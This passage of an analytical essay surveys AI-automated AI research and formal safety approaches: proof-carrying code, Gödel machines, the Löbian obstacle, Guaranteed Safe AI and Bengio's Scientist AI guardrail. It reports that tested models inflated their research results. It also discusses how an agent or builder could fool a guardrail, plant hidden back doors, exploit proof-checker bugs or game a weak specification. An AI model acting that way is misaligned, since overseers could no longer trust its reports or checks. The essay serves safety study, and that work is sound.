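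METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

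AI is much less successful when it has to do a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better training method. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. After adjustment for training speed, GPT-5.6 Sol's method, which seemed to come from existing techniques, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

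Both models also inflated their results, so the researchers had to check everything. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to supervise a builder by reading its reports.

Newer models had probably learned about the human method during training, which made the test easier. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reproducing it, while Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce it and gave up. Neither matched the original. Owen and Bye conclude that thinking of ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks. They also note that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

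*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of automated research cover only narrow tasks with easily checked results. In its two case studies, agents did all the engineering for unpublished research projects without help, but the projects' original researchers rejected the results.

METR found a similar gap in November 2026. Its new tests, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks requiring judgement, such as designing new ways to evaluate AI. METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees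 on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

The weakness in designing evaluations matters particularly for self-improvement, because every self-improvement loop needs a score. Current systems can write a faster kernel or a better file editor when somebody supplies the test. If a user asks for a better assistant, people still have to decide what "better" means and write tests that measure it.

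## Builders whose products must come with a proof

Tests check a program only on the inputs somebody tries, while a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. Checking a finished proof is also usually much easier than finding one. Some researchers therefore suggest letting an untrusted builder write any program, as long as it comes with a proof that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. A small, trusted checking program then accepts or rejects the proof. Nobody would need to know whether the builder has goals, because even a hostile builder could deliver only programs whose proofs the checker had accepted.

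### Proof-carrying code

The idea comes from computer security. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, described how the core of an operating system could safely run a program from an untrusted source. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), gave the details:

1. The code consumer, who will run the program, publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may read.
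2. The code producer writes the program and attaches an invariant to each loop. An invariant is a statement that is true every time the program reaches that point.
3. A fixed procedure turns the program, its invariants and the policy into one logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
4. The producer finds a proof of the formula and sends it with the program.
5. The consumer works out the formula again, checks the proof against it, and can then run the program any number of times without further checks.

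Suppose the product is a program that sorts a list of numbers. Its output must be in ascending order and contain exactly the numbers in the input, each the same number of times. Both requirements are necessary. A program that always returned an empty list would meet the first, since an empty list is in ascending order, and a program that returned its input unchanged would meet the second.

One simple method takes the numbers one at a time and puts each into a new list, just before the first larger number, or at the end if there isn't one. The invariant is that the new list is in order and holds exactly the numbers taken so far. This is true at the start, when the new list is empty. Each insertion keeps it true, because everything before the new number is no larger and everything after it is larger. When the input runs out, the numbers taken so far are the whole input, so the output meets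 both requirements for a list of any length.

If somebody tampers with the program or the proof, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. The consumer doesn't need to know who wrote the program, but does have to trust the policy, the procedure that produces the formula, the hardware and the proof checker. Necula's checker was simple enough to fit in a couple of pages of code. The method also made programs faster, because they needed no safety checks while running. Necula's filters for network traffic ran ten times faster than equivalent ones in a standard restricted language.

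The guarantee covers only what the consumer asked for. The two requirements for sorting don't limit how long the program takes or stop it from sending the numbers to a stranger.

### Programs written to be provable

Rice's theorem seems to rule this approach out. It says that no program can decide for every other program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. To see why, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever deletes a file. Take any program *P* that can't touch files, and write a new program that runs *P* and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file exactly when *P* finishes, so the checker could determine whether *P* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every *P*.

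However, a proof checker doesn't have to determine whether every program is safe. It rejects any program that arrives without a valid proof, including many harmless ones. A builder can usually choose among a vast number of programs that do the same job, so it can look for one with an easy proof. In Necula's example, a producer who can't prove that a program stays within the bounds of a list can add a line that checks the bounds each time, which makes the proof easy.

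Young notes in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A builder can again avoid the hard cases. But Young also argues that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as "harm" must be incomplete, and choosing a convenient program doesn't solve that problem.

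### A machine that proves its own improvements

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine applies the same idea to a builder that rewrites itself. *Gödel Machines* (2003) introduced the design, and the survey *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) lists its parts. The starting program contains axioms that describe its hardware, its code and what its designers know about its surroundings. It also contains a utility function and a proof searcher, which searches possible pairs of a new program and a proof. The machine switches to a new program only after proving that switching now has higher expected utility than continuing to search.

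Suppose the machine has ten days to answer letters and answers 10 a day. One possible rewrite deletes the proof searcher and uses the freed computing time to answer 12 a day, or 120 in all. But if the axioms imply that one more day of searching will produce a rewrite that answers 20 a day, waiting would get 10 + 9 × 20 = 190 letters answered, so the machine keeps the searcher. On the last day, deleting the searcher gets 12 letters answered instead of 10, so the machine can delete it. Schmidhuber explicitly allows such rewrites. The machine would protect its ability to change itself for as long as that served its goal, much as Armstrong expected of a planner, and then give it up.

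A Gödel machine is an agent, and its proofs establish only that a change serves its utility function. If that function leaves out something people care about, the machine's changes will provably serve the wrong goal. The machine also can't use an improvement whose benefit it can't prove. To prove that a new assistant would be better for its users, it would need axioms about how those users behave, which nobody has. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids the need for proof by testing changes instead.

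### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found a further problem in 2013, in a paper they announced in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They studied agents that build similar agents, which build similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The problem arises as follows:

1. An agent acts only if it can prove, using a set of axioms and rules *T*, that the action is safe.
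2. It considers building a cleverer successor that uses the same *T* and the same test.
3. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because it can't predict them all. It has to prove in general that whatever the successor does will be safe.
4. It knows that the successor will act only if *T* proves the action safe.
5. It therefore needs to prove that if *T* proves an action safe, the action really is safe. In other words, *T* has to prove that its own proofs can be trusted.

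Here □φ means "*T* proves φ". For every claim φ about safety, the agent needs □φ → φ, meaning that if *T* proves φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove □φ → φ only if it can already prove φ. If *T* could prove □φ → φ for every statement φ, it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to *T* as a new axiom. The enlarged system can prove that *T* does not prove φ. If *T* doesn't prove φ, adding "not φ" can't produce a contradiction, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must then be inconsistent. Since adding "not φ" to *T* produces a contradiction, *T* proves φ.

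By this reasoning, the agent can't approve even an exact copy of itself. This is worse than the familiar problem that some safe programs can't be proven safe, which a cautious developer could accept. Limiting the agent's computing power doesn't avoid the problem, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for reasoners with bounded memory and time.

#### Ways round it

An agent can approve a successor that uses weaker rules. Let *T*₁ be *T* plus the assumption that *T*'s proofs are sound, let *T*₂ be *T*₁ plus the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₁₀ can approve one that uses *T*₉. After ten generations, the latest agent uses plain *T* and can't approve another like itself. Each agent can also prove less than its maker, which is a drawback if successors are supposed to be improvements.

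Another method, parametric polymorphism, puts an unspecified whole number κ into the agent's goal, such as staying safe for κ steps. If the successor proves a claim for κ, the agent accepts it for κ − 1, which is enough because one step has already passed. A commenter on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* notes that such an agent can always approve successors like itself. However, the guarantee covers only a finite period of unknown length. The commenter also says that the agents that could do this accept a good enough result or improve on a fallback plan, rather than find the best plan.

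An agent can also give up certainty and believe only that its successor's proofs are very likely to be right. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties over time.

Leaving approval to people is simpler for a builder without goals. If the checker is separate from the builder and the builder can't replace it, no system has to verify its own reliability. The obstacle returns only when developers ask the builder to make a new checker, which some have now done.

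The checker belongs to Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics and software with proofs. A small core program, the kernel, checks every proof. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Anthropic's Claude, heavily supervised by Joachim Breitner, wrote a new kernel called con-leche and proved it consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that the set theory it relies on is consistent. This assumption came from outside, as the theory of the obstacle requires, but mathematicians already rely on set theory, so the obstacle caused the developers little difficulty.

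### Guaranteed Safe AI

A proof that a program sorts correctly doesn't depend on anything outside the computer. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want similar guarantees about what an AI does to the world. Bengio and Omohundro are among the co-authors. Their approach has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
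- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

The approach doesn't depend on how developers made the AI or whether anyone understands it. People need to understand the verifier, which can be a few hundred lines of code, but not the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0, for no guarantee, to 10, for a proof that people can read. They want at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much it has not yet covered. They also accept estimates of the probability of harm, which are closer to what Bengio's group now plans.

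The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model has a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps guarantees safety with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1%, that bound falls to 37% over a thousand steps. People are especially hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could allow for a range of human behaviours without predicting which one will occur. The verifier would then have to establish safety for every behaviour in that range.

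Writing the specification is even harder. Suppose developers want a chatbot that never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then they need a reliable way to read its beliefs. They could also use a measurable proxy for harm, but a proxy that works in ordinary cases can fail once a powerful system optimises for it.

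The paper's examples show how much this varies. One is translating programs from the programming language C to Rust. The translation must do the same thing as the original and avoid certain security flaws, so the original program supplies much of the specification. Another is a household robot that must ensure "no harm comes to humans", a phrase that somebody would have to turn into mathematics.

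#### The critics

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs work on fully specified systems of rules, and that we have nothing like a complete set of rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Dickson adds that even with complete rules, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the part of the world in question. A reply to the essay, probably by Omohundro, accepts most of the specific points but draws a different conclusion, arguing that AI will soon be much better at mathematics and that society will face much more powerful adversaries.

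Dickson's objection is strong against the robot but weak against the translated program. It still applies in part to software, because a proof about a program assumes the hardware behaves as described. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

Simpler safety properties might be provable even if others are too vague to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials. These would be useful even without a definition of harm.

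### Proofs are no longer the main bottleneck

In 1997, Necula thought the hard part was finding proofs, particularly the invariants, and doubted that his method would work for programs of realistic size. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues still wrote that proving even simple properties of software required a great deal of specialised labour, and they hoped AI would take over the work.

It has largely done so. In a talk in March 2026, de Moura described how a general-purpose AI had converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input. In April, the makers of the messaging service Signal joined two other organisations in a project to verify Signal's protocol and code, as de Moura announced in another talk. In mathematics, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, call AI "remarkably good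 at proving theorems". Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model verify their own papers.

Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed training a prover only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would know little about the outside world and have less opportunity to seek power. But the AI that verified zlib had no special training for proofs. Developers therefore have to assume that the system writing the proofs also knows a great deal about people and computers, including the computer that checks its proofs.

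#### Attacks on the checker

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted proof that the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, is false. Lean accepted the proof because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug. The developers had a fix within an hour of the bug report, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

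De Moura concludes that independent checkers still help, since the false proof needed a different bug in each. Paulson (2026) is less convinced in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Both points are fair, but the danger grows with the strength of the builder, because one that searches hard enough for anything the checker will accept may find a bug in the checker before it finds a correct program. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and users can check a proof with all of them. Con-leche's proof also rules out mistakes in writing the kernel, though the software that compiles and runs it may still have errors.

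### Stating what to prove

A correct proof can prove the wrong statement. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives the example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

Developers would notice that mistake when every attempt at a proof failed. A specification that requires too little is more dangerous because it makes the proof easier. If a developer forgets to require that a sorting program keep the numbers in its input, a builder can write a program that always returns an empty list and prove in one line that the list is in order. The checker will correctly accept the proof, because the program meets the specification as written.

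Something similar already happens in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of 290 results did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed it did.

Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to produce a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. To be sure what the proof establishes, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of which AI wrote. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are the classification's exceptional cases. Mathematicians had already defined these groups precisely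 on paper, and no such definition exists for a good assistant.

AI can help with specifications too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest asking it to criticise a proposed specification, or to find cases where two candidates give different results. For the sorting program, it might find that one version accepts an empty list and the other doesn't, and a person would know at once which was right. This works well when people recognise the right answer once they see it, but less well for an assistant's long-term effects on its users, because people may disagree about those effects or not know what they are.

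The remaining difficulty therefore depends on the product. For a compression program, the main requirement is that decompressing a file gives back the original, which takes one line to write. A general assistant is much harder, but developers can still prove useful things about the ordinary code around its language model. For example, they could require a proof that the assistant never spends more than $50 without the user's confirmation, never opens files outside one folder, and sends email only to addresses the user has approved. The proof would treat the model's output as arbitrary, so the limits would hold even if the model were hostile.

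The assistant could still send an approved contact a persuasive lie. Developers could forbid it from sending email, but then it would be much less useful. To allow honest messages and block harmful ones by proof, they would need to define honesty and harm mathematically, which is much of what aligning an agent would require.

The limits on money, files and email also allow many possible assistants, and a builder with goals of its own could pick one that serves those goals. Proofs can reduce the damage a bad builder does when the product is as open-ended as an assistant, but developers still have good reason to care what kind of builder they have.

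## Scientist AI and the agents to be built on it

Bengio co-authored the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, but his own programme tries to avoid the proposal's hardest step, writing a formula for harm. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he called this "essentially impossible" where people and society are involved. He would instead describe harm in ordinary language and ask a trustworthy predictor how likely it is. That predictor is the core of Scientist AI, which he is developing at LawZero, a nonprofit he helps to lead.

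The 2025 paper set out the programme without equations. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues turned it into a list of formal requirements and proved a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor.

### From text to probabilities

An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, so it also learns how people flatter, bluff and pursue goals in writing. Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, but software would first turn each statement into a record of who made it, where and when, a step the group calls contextualisation. "X" becomes "someone claimed X", which is true even if X is false. A much smaller set of records would state facts directly, such as measurements, proven theorems and program outputs. The two kinds of record have different formats, so a user can later ask about the world, rather than about what people say, by putting the question in the factual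 format.

The predictor learns to estimate how likely one statement is, given others. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the result of updating an initial set of probabilities, called the prior, on all the recorded evidence. The prior should favour short explanations.

Suppose developers want to know whether a software library is safe to include in an assistant, and the prior probability that it is safe is 80%. Hundreds of forum posts praise the library. If the seller of an unsafe library would have paid for praise, the posts are about as likely whether or not the library is safe, so they barely change the probability. But in one recorded test the library sent data to an unknown address, which had a 1% chance of happening if the library is safe and a 50% chance if it isn't. The odds that it is safe are now 0.8 × 0.01 to 0.2 × 0.5, or a probability of about 7%, but a model that had learned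 to imitate the posts would still recommend it.

A trained component called the explainer proposes hidden causes in plain language, such as the possibility that the seller paid for the posts. The predictor estimates how likely each cause is and can average over them to reach its answer. Whenever a record shows that someone claimed X, the explainer must include "X is true" among the possible causes. The predictor therefore has to estimate how likely X is to be true, even in subjects such as psychology, where the data contain little except claims.

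The explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a neutral estimator checks its ideas. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to a limited but reliable verifier checking the arguments of a powerful prover. The comparison is helpful, but it assumes that the verifier is reliable. Here the verifier is a large neural network, unlike Necula's short proof checker, and the group has to establish its reliability.

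Wiblin asked whether the factual form would keep its meaning outside mathematics and the hard sciences, where verified facts are rare. He could imagine it generalising well or failing completely. Bengio replied that any failure would take the form of uncertainty, with the AI giving probabilities far from 0 and 1. That would be safe, but the 2026 paper treats the point as an assumption for experiments to test. The point matters a lot when someone asks the AI to build a better assistant, because nearly all the evidence about what people want from an assistant consists of things people have said.

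### The guardrail

The predictor only produces probabilities. A scaffold decides what to do with them, following explicit rules that people can audit. Before it releases an answer, it asks the predictor how likely a specified harm *H* would be if it released the answer and if it withheld it. The guardrail compares the two using log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and withholds the answer if

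log-odds(*H* if released) − log-odds(*H* if withheld) ≥ α

where α is a threshold that people choose. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the difference is 0.70, so a threshold of 0.5 blocks it. An answer that raises the chance from 50% to 60% has a difference of only 0.41 and gets through, although it adds ten percentage points instead of one. The rule is therefore strict about making rare disasters more likely, which suits its purpose, and more lenient about harms that are already likely.

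It also assumes that saying nothing is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where silence is risky, such as a system that warns nurses about patients whose condition is worsening, need a separate analysis.

Descriptions of harm in English are open to interpretation, and the group wants to use this ambiguity to make the system more cautious. In the version that Bengio and colleagues described in 2025, the guardrail estimates the chance that an action breaks at least one plausible reading of a safety rule. A system searching for high scores would instead use the ambiguity as a loophole. The drawback of the guardrail is that a vague rule may block a lot of useful work. For example, if a rule forbids assistants that make their users dependent, some reasonable reading of it probably forbids most good assistants.

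### Consequence invariance

None of this would help if the predictor biased its answers to bring about outcomes it preferred. The main protection against this is consequence invariance, which Bengio's group defines informally and formally.

Informally, the rule is that training must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the real, predicted or desired effects of its answers. This applies to the objective, the method of updating the network and the choice of which saved version to keep. Developers therefore cannot use reinforcement learning on outcomes or keep whichever version made the best forecasts after release. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, as it forecasts anything else.

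Developers may also record what happens after release and train a later predictor on those records. This is reasonable, since otherwise the system could never learn anything new. But the rule applies to one training run at a time, so it doesn't prevent the drift that results when developers repeatedly keep the successor that does best in use.

The formal definition uses a symmetry, which is an exchange of possible futures that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats every predictor the same as its counterpart under this exchange.

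The 2026 paper illustrates this with a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step. The system announces the chance of a rise, and any announcement between 25% and 75% becomes the true chance. A predictor could steer the number toward 10 by announcing 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above, and every forecast would be accurate. But if up and down are swapped, the same behaviour steers the number toward −10. The predictor favours one of two futures that the prior treats alike, so it is not consequence-invariant.

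A predictor that steers the number toward 0 passes the test, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries a real situation has, which they do not analyse, and that the property is difficult to check from a system's behaviour.

A half-trained network will almost certainly make asymmetric errors, so the paper requires this symmetry only of the training process, not of each predictor produced along the way. This leaves open what those predictors might do.

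### The safety bound

Perfect training would end at the posterior, which Bengio and colleagues prove is consequence-invariant. Real training stops earlier, and might stop at a predictor that happens to be dangerous. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H*, over the whole period of use, by more than *A*_safe, a limit the designers set. The posterior's probabilities determine the size of the rise.

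The proof sorts all possible predictors into bands according to their loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. It then goes as follows:

1. Before training, the network's weights are random. In each band, some fraction of these random predictors is dangerous. *R*_shell is the largest such fraction in any band.
2. Training may make dangerous predictors more common within a band. *C*_bad is the most that it can multiply their share by, in any band and at any step.
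3. At every step of training, the dangerous share of each band is therefore at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell.
4. The overall chance of a dangerous predictor is the average of these shares, weighted by the chance that training is in each band. Those weights add up to 1, so the average can't exceed *C*_bad × *R*_shell either.

In symbols, where *B* stands for a band:

P(dangerous) = Σ P(dangerous | *B*) × P(*B*) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

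If one in a trillion random predictors were dangerous in the worst band, and training could make such predictors at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a billion.

The algebra is sound, so the safety case depends on whether the two factors are small. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

#### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

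The argument for a small *R*_shell is that serious harm takes coordination. In the paper's illustration, the predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and *H* is severe harm to many initially healthy users. The chatbot would have to influence each user gradually, and the guardrail would have to approve every step. Suppose there are 100 users with 100 critical moments each, and 1% of the predictors in a band would misjudge any given moment. If the errors were independent, the fraction of predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

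The paper warns that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. This warning matters more than the number because neural networks generalise, so errors on similar questions often have the same cause. A predictor that underestimates slow manipulation would probably get most of the 10,000 judgements wrong. If 1% of the predictors in a band had that flaw, about 1% of the band could be dangerous.

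An appendix partly allows for this by counting only the errors that are effectively independent. According to the appendix, there are far fewer of these than questions the predictor can answer, which makes the right combination extremely rare. But the appendix also includes the caveat that the combination can be much less rare if the harmful errors lie along directions in which predictors vary a lot with little change in loss.

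Another difficulty is that *R*_shell describes random networks with a certain loss. A network that predicts human behaviour accurately may have learned to run its own search, unlike a typical random network. Almost no random network predicts well, so nobody can estimate the dangerous share of the accurate ones by generating networks and checking them. The paper suggests using sampling methods from statistical physics instead. Testers could also search a narrow band of loss values for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

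#### Why training might not favour them

Even if dangerous predictors are rare, training might favour them. Belrose and Pope objected to counting arguments because gradient descent doesn't choose at random from everything that fits the data, and the paper includes the factor *C*_bad to address this objection. The theorem requires only that *C*_bad be finite. The argument that it is small depends on consequence invariance. If training provides no signal about the effects of answers, it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

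This seems right about deliberate steering, since a predictor gains nothing in training from a harmful plan. It is less clear that accidents must be small. Training rewards predictors for modelling people well, and a predictor that does so may be closer to one that manipulates them. Bengio and colleagues propose testing this by checking, among predictors with similar loss, whether the quantities that guide training, such as the gradients, also identify the ones that behave dangerously in a stand-in task. If they do, *C*_bad may be large.

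#### A perfect predictor behind an imperfect guardrail

The safety case also needs the posterior to be safe behind the guardrail. The threshold for single answers doesn't ensure this, because small increases in the odds of harm can accumulate. If a thousand answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects added up, the total increase would be 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The paper proposes dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers but leaves the details to whoever deploys the system.

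Readers who doubt the claim about *C*_bad can rely on a simpler result in another appendix. As computing power increases, the trained predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the predictor will be too once it has enough computing power. The result doesn't establish how much is enough.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers only hidden goals that arise within a single predictor. It does not cover misuse, honest mistakes, agents built around the predictor, interactions between several predictors, questions designed to fool the predictor, or a prior or dataset that somebody has rigged to produce harmful answers.

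*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, is similarly careful and describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions. But it also quotes LawZero's head of research and development calling Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring the most advanced AI systems. Those systems are agents that may look for actions their monitor will wrongly approve, and the proof doesn't cover questions designed to fool the predictor. The theorem therefore gives a reason to trust that the guardrail isn't colluding with the agent, but the agent might still fool it.

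The theorem also takes the harmful event *H* as given. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of *H* a difficult normative question, and write that a definition able to withstand optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They say theirs doesn't have to be that good, because *H* affects only the guardrail and the analysis. This is a fair reply for the predictor, since nothing in its training optimises against the definition. But an agent searching for actions that the guardrail will allow would optimise against it, and so would a builder that tries out many programs.

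### Extending the argument to a builder

Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to help design more capable AI, but their safety case doesn't cover a predictor that helps write an agent's code. The analysis below extends their argument to that case, using the request for a better assistant as an example. A generator, perhaps the explainer or an ordinary language model, would propose programs. The predictor would estimate how well each program would serve its users and how likely it was to cause harm, and the scaffold would release one of them.

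The builder's guardrail may have only one chance to catch a problem, whereas the chatbot's guardrail had 10,000. If it mistakenly approves an assistant with a hidden fault, that assistant could run on millions of computers for years. With the paper's illustrative error rate, 1% of predictors would make this single mistake, compared with a fraction of 10^−20000 that would make the thousands of coordinated errors needed to cause the same harm through a conversation.

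The authors would probably answer that a single error would have to be very large. Their argument covers harms that require either many errors by the guardrail or very large ones. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% if the scaffold withholds the program, and the posterior probability of harm is 50% if the scaffold releases it. With a threshold of 0.5, the predictor would have to estimate the second probability at below about 0.16%, roughly 300 times too low.

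This is a good answer for plainly dangerous programs, such as one that openly copies itself onto other people's computers. A predictor with any competence at reading code would be unlikely to make so large an error about it. But the bound depends on such errors being rare among predictors with the same loss, and even a large error on one question has little effect on the loss, which is an average over an enormous number of questions. If the loss used squared differences in log-odds and the question about this program had a millionth of the total weight, the error would add only 0.00004. The paper requires training to give safety questions significant weight as a group, but the question about one program is a tiny part of that group.

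Because of the way networks generalise, a predictor that misjudges one hidden back door will probably misjudge similar ones. Testers could therefore plant similar back doors in other programs and see whether the guardrail detects them, but they would have to think of the right kind of fault.

The predictor can also make very large honest mistakes about code. The ideal posterior accounts for everything the code logically implies, but a real network has limited time. It might take a week of analysis to discover that a program behaves differently after a certain date, and a network that answers in a minute could confidently miss it. The group proposes that the predictor learn how reliable its predictions are and reject what it can't assess. But failing to recognize its own uncertainty would be an ordinary mistake, which the proof doesn't cover. Ordinary mistakes may be the most likely way for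 a bad program to get through.

Searching through many programs makes this worse. Suppose the generator proposes 10,000 assistants, 100 of them have a serious hidden fault, and the guardrail misses 1% of the faulty ones. On average, one faulty program will get through. If the fault also makes that program look better, perhaps because the program runs faster by skipping slow security checks, the scaffold may well rank it first. Consequence invariance doesn't prevent this, because it restricts how developers train the predictor, not how a scaffold chooses among programs.

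Developers can give the guardrail more chances to prevent harm by keeping it running after release, so that every payment or email the assistant proposes needs separate approval. They could also start with a few hundred users, and formal proofs could limit what the program can do in the meantime. Serious harm would then again require repeated errors, as the authors expect. These measures use more computing power, and they don't help with a product that does its damage in one step or runs where nobody checks it.

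A new guardrail would be the riskiest thing for the AI to build. If the old guardrail wrongly approves a bad replacement, all the replacement's later errors have a single cause, and the argument from coordination no longer applies. Developers could avoid this by training each new predictor from scratch under the same rules, so that the theorem applies to each one. The AI would then contribute only to the training code, which is short compared with a trained network, and people could check that the code contains no signal about consequences. This is much safer than letting a predictor edit its own weights.

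Bengio and colleagues noted in the 2025 paper that asking the system for plans could bring back instrumental goals, because choosing highly rated plans resembles maximising a reward. As a further safeguard, they suggested setting questions in an imaginary world that doesn't include the AI's computations, so that it doesn't come up with plans that alter its own code. The method doesn't suit developers who want to know how to improve the AI, because their questions have to include its code.

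### Bengio's plan for safe agents

Bengio no longer presents Scientist AI mainly as an alternative to agents. He told 80,000 Hours that he had explained the idea poorly by focusing on predictors when companies are demanding and building agents. The guardrail is meant to reduce the risk from existing agents in the short term, and the longer-term aim is to build an agent from the predictor.

In the basic method, the system queries the predictor for the probability that an action will achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, and uses the answers to choose what to do. Wiblin recalled that critics had once objected that this makes an oracle so easy to turn into an agent. Bengio now regards that ease as an advantage, provided that the agent is as safe as the predictor.

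Bengio sees the main danger in training the part that chooses actions separately from the guardrail. If that part is much smarter than the guardrail, it can find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, much as people find prompts that get round a chatbot's restrictions. He considers a fully adversarial contest between the two hopeless because no guardrail will ever be perfect. He proposes training both parts together, as a single network that answers questions about which action to take and about the probability of harm. The network would also estimate how reliable its answers are, and training would keep it from choosing actions whose risk it cannot estimate reliably.

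Bengio says that similar mathematics would make such an agent astronomically unlikely to achieve any goal that is both harmful and difficult. A goal is "difficult" in this sense if a random network could achieve it only by incredible luck. The 2026 paper does not prove this, since it leaves agents to later work. The plan deals well with an agent that tries to beat its guardrail, but less well with mistakes that the agent and guardrail share. If the network is confidently wrong about some action, both will be wrong about it, and an agent that searches for promising actions will tend to find such actions. Bengio says the guarantee doesn't formally depend on perfect estimates of uncertainty, but in practice much would depend on how good those estimates are in unfamiliar situations.

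The agent could learn practical skills from records of what other agents did and what happened next, without being rewarded for its own results. Wiblin wondered whether it would be clumsy at everyday tasks such as using web pages, as earlier language models were until they had a lot of extra training. Bengio thinks the records would be enough, and that better reasoning might even make Scientist AI more capable than current systems. Wiblin was sceptical because, if that were true, companies would presumably be investing in the method. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that the companies were too focused on competing to consider a different approach.

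#### Experiments

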